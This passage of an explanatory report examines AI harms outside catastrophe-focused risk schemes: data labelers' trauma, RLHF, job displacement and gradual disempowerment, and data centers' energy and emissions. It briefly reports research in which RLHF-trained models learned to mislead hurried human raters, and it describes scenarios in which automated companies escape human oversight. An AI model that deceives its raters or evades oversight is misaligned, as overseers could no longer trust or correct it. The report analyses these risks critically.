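3. The developer trains the classifier to predict the workers' choices. For a new passage, it estimates the probability that each category applies.
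4. The developer sets a cutoff. A low one catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.
5. The filter checks the chatbot's answers before users see them, and can also remove similar text from the training data of later models.

Difficult cases are the most useful for training a classifier because they mark where a category ends, but workers have to read them especially closely. One Sama employee asked OpenAI how to label a story in which the victim of an assault later seems to consent, and Perrigo found no answer in the project's documents.

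Human ratings can also shape a chatbot's behavior directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote model answers for the chatbot to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score such that:

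P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88 percent. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. People never read most of these answers, so a limited number of human judgments governs a very large number of outputs.

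To teach a chatbot to refuse requests for violent material, a developer needs examples of both refusing and complying, and someone has to read the examples of complying. The method therefore exposes workers to some violent material, but a developer can change the pace of work, the pay, the length of exposure and the quality of counseling without giving up the filter.

### Specialists and AI feedback

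Developers have found ways to use fewer low-paid raters. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a list of written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and these choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness. People still rated helpfulness. A company using this method can train a chatbot to refuse violent requests without paying anyone to label thousands of violent answers, though people still have to check whether the training worked.

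As models improved, developers also needed raters who could judge advanced work. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. That autumn the recruiting firm Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and scientists to AI companies, said its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average, a rate at which they would earn Sama's lowest monthly salary in under three hours.

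The higher average does little for the lowest-paid workers. The association's members still say they earn a few dollars a day, and its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told 404 Media that months of annotating pornography and posing as a sex chatbot had left him with insomnia and unable to feel desire. Newer products also expose workers to new kinds of content. Sama's annotators had to watch intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including bathroom visits, according to an investigation that HapaKenya (2026) describes. Kenya's data protection office opened an inquiry in March 2026.

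### Why catastrophe-focused schemes omit it

Schemes built around catastrophe leave out this harm because much of it happens before anyone deploys the model, the finished model does not cause it, and the number of people hurt is small. The first two are good reasons to leave both this harm and pollution out of a company's release tests.

Under most definitions, the size of the harm is a good reason to exclude these injuries. Even if all of Sama's 3,000 workers in Kenya had been seriously injured, the harm would be far smaller than a million deaths. Size is less clearly a good reason under California's law, which has a threshold of 51 deaths or serious injuries. By Rowe's count, 51 people worked on the OpenAI project, and the psychiatrist made 144 diagnoses among the Facebook moderators. The law's other conditions would still exclude these injuries.

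There may also be a less principled reason. Migineishvili and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and others that regulating technology by anticipating its risks tends to obscure harms that are hard to quantify and to exclude harms to marginalized groups. Data work fits this description. Contractors employ the workers, confidentiality agreements stop them from talking, and OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, so someone drawing up a list of risks in San Francisco or London could easily never come across them.

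### Do bad conditions make models less safe?

One argument for including data work in a catastrophe-focused scheme is that bad working conditions are a risk factor, making dangerous AI failures more likely. People have proposed several ways this could happen, but the evidence for each covers only some of the steps between working conditions and failure.

The most obvious concern is that tired or underpaid raters give worse labels. Moderators in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describe rushing their judgments and losing pay over automated metrics. At Sama, workers who had to correct their labels in unpaid time had a reason not to raise doubts about them. But neither source measures accuracy, and higher pay may not improve it. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for simple online tasks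 and found that people who earned more did more work, but no more accurately.

The effect of raters' mistakes also depends on whether those mistakes are independent. If raters are right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority of three will be right about 90 percent of the time, so a developer can improve accuracy by collecting more labels. This does not work if pressure leads raters to make the same mistakes, such as favoring answers that look right at a glance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to difficult questions. After training on human preferences, the model was better at persuading them but no better at the task, and they accepted wrong answers more often. More time might reduce this safety problem, but the researchers did not compare hurried raters with unhurried ones.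 A direct test would train two models on ratings from people working under different conditions and compare how the models behave.

Workers may also pass tasks to chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 online workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries came from a language model. Payment by the task gives workers a reason to use chatbots, though the researchers did not vary the pay to test its effect. The danger is that a developer may believe humans have independently checked its model when another model, perhaps one that misses the same problems, has done the checking. AI feedback does not automatically make a model less safe, and developers now use it deliberately.

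There is less evidence that badly treated contractors leak sensitive material. In June 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale AI's project documents, some of them about confidential work for Google, Meta and xAI, in files that anyone with the link could open. The documents were exposed because of how the company shared them, not because a resentful worker leaked them. A contractor who earns very little could be easier to bribe, but this case doesn't show it. The confidentiality agreements that protect a developer's methods can also make working conditions worse. The Data Labelers Association wants to change these agreements because they make it harder for members to talk about what the work does to them.

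For red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model produce dangerous or abusive content so that its developer can fix the weakness, the safety work itself can cause injury. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) compares them with actors, therapists and war photographers, whose jobs also expose them to disturbing situations, and proposes that employers borrow protections from those professions. The paper argues mostly by analogy and does not measure how many testers become ill. An earlier study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), suggests that working conditions matter. Its 324 participants attacked Anthropic's models after a warning about the content and could choose their own topics. Those who answered a survey about their well-being were mostly positive, whereas nobody at Sama described the work that way. Testers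 who burn out probably take useful experience with them, but neither paper shows that models became less safe as a result.

The Sama case contains one direct link between working conditions and safety work. Sama stopped delivering safety labels eight months early, and four employees told Perrigo that managers had blamed the publicity about its treatment of Facebook moderators. Bad conditions, or at least their exposure, seem to have lost OpenAI a supplier of safety data. OpenAI evidently coped with the loss, because it released ChatGPT with the filter nine months later.

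None of this comes close to an estimate of how much improving working conditions would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which Ord's definition of a risk factor requires. The effect is probably small for weapons and cyberattacks, where developers rely on specialists to test their models. It could be larger for ratings that shape a model's general behavior, since one of the main fears about loss of control is that a model will learn to fool its raters.

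### Exploitation without a safety argument

One objection to these arguments is that exploitation is wrong whether or not it makes models less safe. If researchers found that exhausted people label text as accurately as rested ones, or if AI feedback replaced human raters entirely, the safety case for helping Okinyi would disappear even though he would be no better off.

The safety argument can also lead to the wrong remedy. A developer that cares only about the quality of its labels can replace its raters with a model, or with people who have not yet read anything disturbing. Alex Kairu, another of the petitioners, moved from the OpenAI project to labeling pictures of cars, and told Rowe that his mental health was deteriorating and nobody asked how he was. Because he was no longer on the project, a developer concerned only with label quality would have seen no problem left to fix.

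The objection is right, but it doesn't follow that data work belongs on a list of catastrophic risks. Nuclear regulators limit power station workers' radiation doses under separate rules from those meant to prevent a meltdown, and nobody has to show that a sick worker makes a meltdown more likely. Rules that call for AI developers to filter data and train models to refuse dangerous requests could likewise limit how long workers spend on violent text each day and require counseling that continues after their contracts end.

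Better pay, at least, would have been cheap in the Sama case. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI's $200,000 would have bought 16,000 hours of work. Raising pay by $1.50 an hour, enough to double the junior labelers' take-home pay, would have cost $24,000.

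## Job displacement as a route to losing human influence

Job displacement is the harm that writers most often bring back into catastrophe-focused schemes, which tend to omit it. It has a clearer link to the loss of human control than a data worker's trauma does, because people might lose their say if nobody needed their work. Hendrycks and colleagues sketched a version of this idea in 2023, treating mass unemployment as a stage on the way to enfeeblement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed it into a full theory in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system tries to seize power and each one does roughly what its owner asked.

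### From lost work to lost influence

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well, partly because they cannot function without human labor.
2. AI replaces that labor.
3. Governments and companies then have less reason to give people what they need.
4. People lose their influence permanently, because they have no means left of getting it back.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter even more. In their example, growers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they do work that somebody wants. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave many rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Culture depends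 on people too, since a belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually dies out with them.

Competition would push employers to automate, much as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues identify two more pressures. Labor law makes people more expensive than machines, because employers don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for an AI system. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

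Once AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, and companies profit less from making what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little revenue if its citizens are poor or badly educated. Automated police and soldiers do not refuse orders, so the threat of revolt no longer restrains rulers. And if AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, harmful ideas can spread even if they destroy the people who believe them.

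Normally people can use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that restrains companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work if all institutions stopped needing people at about the same time. Companies that profit from automation could spend those profits lobbying for laws that increase them further. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably in a booming economy that they no longer direct. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction.

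Wages could rise for years before this happened. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Good wages are therefore not evidence against the theory, which makes it hard to test in time to respond.

The first three steps describe familiar incentives, but the fourth needs far more support than it has. Kulveit and colleagues offer no probability of their own but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. That figure is a personal guess from a post about why Critch works in health technology. The expert survey's 11 percent for inequality and unemployment does not support the fourth step either, because that harm could count as "catastrophic" through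 lost pay alone. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included two of the Kulveit paper's authors, discuss the related idea that small losses of personal autonomy could accumulate until they disrupt society, but call it "highly speculative".

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Given the progress of the past two years, that is one of their safer assumptions. They also assume that governments would stop serving people they no longer needed, which is less certain.

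### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares an economy that runs on AI with countries that already live on something other than their citizens' work. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." A government that sells oil can pay its army without taxing anyone, so it gains little from good schools or a thriving middle class. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI income to face the same incentive in a stronger form, because an oil industry still needs some workers and its wells eventually run dry.

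Their theory is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who also cite rentier states, but it has more obvious winners, because the people who own or govern the AI systems become very powerful, at least for a while. In gradual disempowerment, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, even these people may lose control because the systems make too many decisions too quickly for anyone to oversee.

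Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other governments depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the average rich country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

However, some of Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that the source of a government's income does not by itself determine how it treats people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and autocrats ruled both. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine attribute Oman's better record to its rulers' fear of revolt, and think AI surveillance and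 cheap drones would remove that fear.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, argues that Norway escaped the resource curse because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that Norway and the Congo, the series' example of a cursed country, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. A modeling study described by Princeton University gives the explanation some support. In the model, regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the curse, though a shock can still push a diversified economy into a dependence that is hard to escape. Today's rich democracies would therefore start from a good position to avoid a similar curse from AI, but they could still fall into it.

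AI also differs from oil because competitors can keep finding ways to produce it more cheaply. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) that with enough competition AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did. Nobody could then collect oil-like profits from it, and much of the gain would go to customers and small businesses. But employers would need human workers even less if AI were cheap.

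### What happens to the lost wage

A list of harms can include a translator's loss of income as a harm in itself. In theories of how job displacement erodes human influence, her loss counts only if it weakens people's control over their institutions. One translator's loss doesn't weaken that control, and neither do a million such losses if the translators find worse-paid work, because the economy still depends on human labor.

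Automating a country's call centers would eliminate far more jobs than automating its riot police. But anyone who worries mainly about power should worry more about the police, because officers sometimes have to decide whether to fire on a crowd, and automation would take that decision away from them.

The two ways of framing job displacement favor different policies:

| Policy | If lost income is the harm | If lost influence is the harm |
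|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Replace some of the pay | Little effect |
| Retraining | Helps if it leads to a job | Helps until AI can do the new job too |
| Basic income paid from taxes on AI | Replaces the pay | Could leave people dependent on a government that doesn't need them |
| Human control of police, courts and armies | Saves few jobs | High priority |
| Limits on what AI systems may own | Little effect | High priority |

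Concerns about income and influence conflict most over basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, which would solve most of the income problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people rely on the state rather than the economy for protection. People have some leverage over a government that needs their taxes, but if it paid them out of AI wealth instead, it would have leverage over them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not.

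Kulveit and colleagues support redistribution through progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidize human participation in important sectors. They also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI "delegates" that would argue for individual people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around limits that cost them more money. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the loss of human influence. In *The Intelligence Curse*, on the podcast Limitless, Drago and Laine discuss remedies including defensive technology, open-source AI and democratization.

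Most of these measures would not help someone laid off this year. A government concerned only with the loss of human influence could reasonably wait until labor's role in the economy had visibly collapsed, and fund human judges in the meantime. The safety argument for treating data workers better has the same weakness, because it also values people's welfare for its effect on something else.

### Jobs by late 2026

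Neither theory requires much displacement to have happened yet, and little has. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss.

They did find a problem among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, meaning those in which AI can do or help with many of the tasks. Employment of these workers was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. The UN panel had reported the gap as of July 2025, when it was roughly 15 percent, according to Huxiu's summary of the update (2026). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because more of them left, so it does not mean that 19 percent of them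 lost their jobs to AI.

This fits a prediction in the Effective Altruism Forum summary of *The Intelligence Curse* that replacement will start with freezes on entry-level hiring and move up through waves of layoffs. So far only the first part has happened, and AI may not be the only cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to higher interest rates.

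Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government household survey and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Their unemployment rate was no higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

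Both results could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted in the exposed occupation, but is not counted as unemployed either. If many graduates have done this, the harm so far is mostly worse jobs, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

The labor chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report reaches similar findings from slightly older data. Bengio and colleagues report that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. They also cite a national study in the United States that, like the Danish data the UN panel cites, showed no link between AI and total employment. Other studies they cite found narrower effects. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Demand for freelancers who could program machine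 learning systems rose by 24 percent after the release.

Other figures depend on someone's opinion about what caused the job losses. From January to October 2026, American employers announced 617,189 job cuts and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, according to a Yam News report by Fang (2026). They blamed AI for only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These figures measure only the reasons companies gave, and some of those may be the "AI washing" that the UN panel warned about.

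Workers report far more job losses from AI than employers do. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Applied to some 160 million workers, that would be nearly 5 million people, whereas employers blamed AI for about 176,000 announced cuts from January 2025 through October 2026. The periods differ, and many cuts are never announced, but a gap this large suggests that neither figure is a reliable count. Both figures also omit people who were never hired.

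### The share of income that goes to employees

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services. Their share for the full year is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

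The 49.6 percent figure bears directly on gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues treat labor's share of the economy as a measure of human influence. In January 2025 they wrote that this share had stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. The two figures come from different measures, so the difference between them does not show a ten-point fall. A third measure, for businesses outside farming, does show a long decline, to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

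Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT. Axios' Matt Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the measure was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The drop to that range accounts for roughly 9 to 12 of the 13 points. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, lists globalization, weaker unions and older forms of automation among the causes.

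Pay can fall as a share of national income even while workers as a group earn more. Suppose pay starts at 51 percent of national income. If total pay then grows by 3 percent while national income grows by 6 percent, pay's share falls to 49.6 percent. International Business Times reports a similar pattern, with corporate profits growing much faster than pay. AI may well contribute to those profits without replacing any workers, for example when a company sells chips to data centers.

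The 49.6 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a growing share of American income goes to owners, but very weak evidence that AI is displacing workers. To connect that shift to displacement, economists would need a measure like the "AI share of GDP," which Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track separately from labor and other capital.

### Would people without jobs lose their rights?

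Political rights do not obviously depend on economic usefulness. People who lose their jobs keep the vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most democracies they vote, draw pensions and often have more political influence than the young.

Defenders of the theory can reply that pensioners live among workers who fund their pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. No government has yet faced a whole population whose work it did not need. Rentier states come closest, and the evidence from them partly supports the objection. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

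Even the worst rentier states still need human soldiers, police and officials, which gives their citizens some protection. AI might remove that protection by replacing those workers. Established democracies seem fairly safe from the effects of unemployment alone, but they would be much less safe if they also automated the work of the people who carry out a government's orders. On Ord's definition, job displacement could still be a risk factor, but how much it added to the risk would depend heavily on what else governments had automated.

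### Shared income and new work

Taxes and ownership could spread the income from AI even if few people worked. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Owning a share of such a fund, or of the AI companies, might also address part of the worry about basic income. An owner has a legal claim that does not depend on each year's budget, though a government would still have to enforce it.

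Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats owned most of what was valuable at the start of the industrial revolution, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, which makes the example less alarming. It shows that owners can lose influence without losing their livelihoods, which is the milder outcome in the theory and, for most people, much better than poverty.

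The oldest objection is that automation has always created new work. Bengio and colleagues agree that past transitions caused serious hardship for displaced workers but later brought strong wage gains for many others. The reply, as in the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that an AI able to do nearly every task could also do the new ones. Economists disagree largely because they assume different things about whether AI will become that capable, and studies of employment in 2026 cannot settle the question.

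New work may also keep people influential without being good for them. Bengio and colleagues report that when AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do the job but it pays less. This is reassuring if the concern is losing human influence, because employers still need people, but an ordinary list of AI harms would include the lower pay for skilled workers. In Dixon's survey, twice as many workers said they had found a job created by AI as said they had lost one to it. The survey gave data labeler as one example of a job created by AI.

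## Data centers: from environmental footprint to catastrophic risk

The environmental footprint of data centers is less obviously linked to catastrophe than job displacement is, since heavy water use doesn't cause people to lose control of their government. Writers and campaigners have still connected the footprint to catastrophe in three ways. AI's emissions add to climate change, which could make other disasters more likely. An automated industry might one day use up the land, water and air that people need. Anger about the footprint could also help stop the construction of data centers, and perhaps the development of superintelligence.

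### Electricity, carbon and water

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. The agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* has a slightly higher forecast of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in its scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

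Data centers used 1.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, out of a total that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Their share of the growth was larger, at about 70 terawatt-hours, or some 8 percent of the worldwide increase that year. These figures cover all data centers, including those that stream films and process bank payments. Consumption at centers built for AI rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

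Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use because power grids are getting cleaner. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) summarizes the November forecast, in which natural gas supplies around 60 percent of data centers' electricity in the United States by 2030, renewables supply around 70 percent in the European Union, and coal supplies nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China. In the agency's earlier 2026 forecast, data center emissions double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. That implies about 175 million tonnes now, a little under 0.5 percent of the 38 billion tonnes the world emits from energy. If hardware and buildings make up 30 to 50 percent of lifetime emissions, including them would raise the current figure to between 250 and 350 million tonnes.

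Water is the least certain of the three. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centers consumed about 560 billion litres a year, including water used by the power stations that supply them. That is about 0.014 percent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometers of fresh water the world takes each year from rivers, lakes and the ground. But the global share is a poor measure of local impact, because a town whose wells run low cannot use water on another continent.

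### From one prompt to a year

Figures for a single prompt sound very different. Three companies published some in the summer of 2025:

| Company and unit | Electricity | Carbon dioxide equivalent | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.03 grams | 0.26 millilitres |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 watt-hours | Not given | 0.32 millilitres |
| Mistral, answer of about 300 words | Not given | 1.14 grams | 45 millilitres |

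Google explained its method in the most detail, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave the company's figures in a blog post without explaining how they were calculated. Mistral's water figure is more than 170 times Google's, probably in large part because the two companies counted different things. Google counted the water used to cool its data centers but not the water used by power stations. It also reduced its carbon figure by counting the clean electricity it buys. At the average emissions of the world's data centers, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.09 grams, three times Google's carbon figure.

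To get from a prompt to a yearly total, suppose that a chatbot answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is what OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in mid-2025, and that each uses as much electricity as Google's median prompt:

0.24 watt-hours × 2.5 billion prompts × 365 days = 0.22 terawatt-hours

That is about 0.05 percent of what data centers used in 2025. Sending 20 prompts a day uses less than 2 kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as an electric oven uses in an hour. The IEA similarly estimates that if a simple AI prompt replaced every conventional internet search, the prompts would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of data centers' current consumption.

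Simple prompts therefore explain very little of the total. The rest comes from training, from computing that has nothing to do with AI, and from much heavier uses of AI. Generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Suppose that 1 percent of the 2.5 billion daily requests are agent tasks that each use 1,000 times as much:

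240 watt-hours × 25 million tasks × 365 days = 2.2 terawatt-hours

One request in a hundred would then use ten times as much electricity as the other 99 combined. The median would not change, because the middle request would still be a short text prompt. A company can therefore correctly report that a typical prompt uses almost no electricity even when its utility needs new power stations to supply the company.

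This also explains why greater efficiency has not reduced total energy use. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But a person who switches from text answers to a task that takes 1,000 times the energy cancels three years of tenfold gains. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the growth in electricity use to more users and to energy-intensive uses such as agents.

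An individual who sends fewer prompts does little to reduce AI's environmental harm. That harm depends mainly on how companies use agents and video, how many data centers they build, and what power they buy.

### Emissions that AI might save

AI could also reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by adjusting industrial processes or predicting which transformers will fail. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 percent of the energy that final consumers use worldwide. This is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity data centers will use in 2030. If these savings happened and reduced fossil fuel use, the avoided emissions would probably exceed data centers' emissions.

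The estimate depends on companies and governments removing several barriers. Energy companies told the agency that the largest was a lack of digital skills. Limited access to data is another, since policies requiring open electricity data cover only 10 percent of world consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* stresses that AI infrastructure is growing faster than the reforms needed to use it well. Data centers already use electricity, while most of the savings are still only forecast.

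AI may also increase energy use by making economies grow faster. The IEA puts this effect at 1 to 4 percent of world energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people use AI. The savings of 3 percent are within that range, so even if AI delivered all of them, energy demand could stay about the same or rise slightly. The agency thinks energy policy and technology will matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

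The savings are also a poor justification for any particular data center. A program that monitors electrical transformers for signs of failure probably needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier model. A country could get most of the benefits for its power grid without the largest training runs.

### A hundredth of a degree

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the most explicit case that climate change links AI's environmental footprint to catastrophic risk. They argue that AI can raise existential risk without becoming generally intelligent, by making existing dangers more likely. Their diagram has arrows from present AI, through its effects on governments, companies and the public, to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental disaster and other threats. The arrow for carbon emissions from training large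 models runs directly from AI to environmental risk.

They support this arrow with two figures. The first is that the technology industry, which includes far more than AI, produced 3 to 3.6 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. The second is that training a single language model emits 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This second figure comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, and describes an automated search through many model designs, not an ordinary training run. Google researchers later calculated that it was 88 times too high for that search. Even if it were right, it would equal what data centers now emit every minute.

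Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how much any arrow adds to existential risk, and say that putting numbers on them would be "challenging and speculative". A rough estimate is possible for carbon, because warming is nearly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit. Climate scientists' central estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Suppose that data center emissions double to 350 million tonnes by 2035, as the IEA expects, and then stay there until 2100. The total would be about 25 billion tonnes:

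25 billion tonnes × 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes = 0.011°C

Including hardware and buildings might double the estimated warming from data centers to 0.02°C. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a summary of the new outlook. About 1.4°C of this has already happened, so data centers would cause 1 or 2 percent of the remaining warming. Their share may rise if other sources shrink, and Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025.

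Ord guessed very roughly that climate change indirectly adds 0.1 to 1 percentage point to existential risk. One percent of that is 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points. This is close to the earlier calculation from digital companies' emissions and makes the same simplifying assumption that risk rises in proportion to the cause. The upper end is 1 in 10,000, the same as Ord's estimate for natural pandemics.

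The link is therefore real but small, though it would grow if data centers did. To add a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100, they would need to emit about ten times as much as in this calculation. At their present mix of power sources, they would be using about 9,700 terawatt-hours a year, a third of all the electricity the world used in 2025. An economy run largely by AI could conceivably use that much, but emissions would be this high only if the expansion used almost no cleaner power.

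The other path to environmental risk that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe may be more important. They worry that social media algorithms spread misleading claims about the climate and make it harder to agree on policy. If this delayed the world's emissions cuts by one year, the extra 38 billion tonnes would warm the planet by 0.017°C, more than powering every data center until 2100 would. They give no evidence that AI has caused such a delay, and the size of the effect is unknown. They also mention that oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. Both effects depend on how people use AI, so neither is part of the environmental footprint, and measuring a data center's electricity would miss them.

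### An industry that needs no people

In the second route, the environmental damage is itself the catastrophe. Andrew Critch described it in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell one of them, the "production web", in seven stages:

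1. Companies sell software that advises managers, and it becomes good enough to do most of the managers' work. Another version writes software and improves the first.
2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Goods get cheaper, living standards rise in nearly every country, and many people who lose their jobs receive generous payments.
3. Companies that insist on keeping human staff cannot match their rivals' prices. They automate or close.
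4. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, until together they can run with no input from anyone else.
5. Auditors and even the companies' own boards can no longer follow what the companies are doing.
6. The companies have no further need to please people, so less of what they do benefits anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and damage the climate.
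7. People have to decide when and how to stop them. At best this brings decades of hardship and perhaps famine. At worst it leads to war with the companies, or people die before they can organize a response.

The production web scenario shares its early stages with gradual disempowerment, the theory of Kulveit and colleagues in which people may starve because they can no longer afford food. In the production web, however, there may be no farmland left to grow it on.

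*TASRA* is also unusual because it sorts risks by cause and still has a place for pollution. Critch and Russell divide risks into six types based on who is accountable. They ask whether one group created the technology, whether it expected a large effect, expected harm or intended the harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The type called "willful indifference" covers harm that a company expects its AI to cause but doesn't want, when the company proceeds anyway. Pollution and resource depletion are among the examples, so the emissions of a gas-powered data center fit easily in this category.

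Most of the story's assumptions do not hold yet:

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software and robots can do nearly every job | Increasingly true of work on a computer, much less so of physical work |
| Automated companies can supply one another with everything they need | Far from true |
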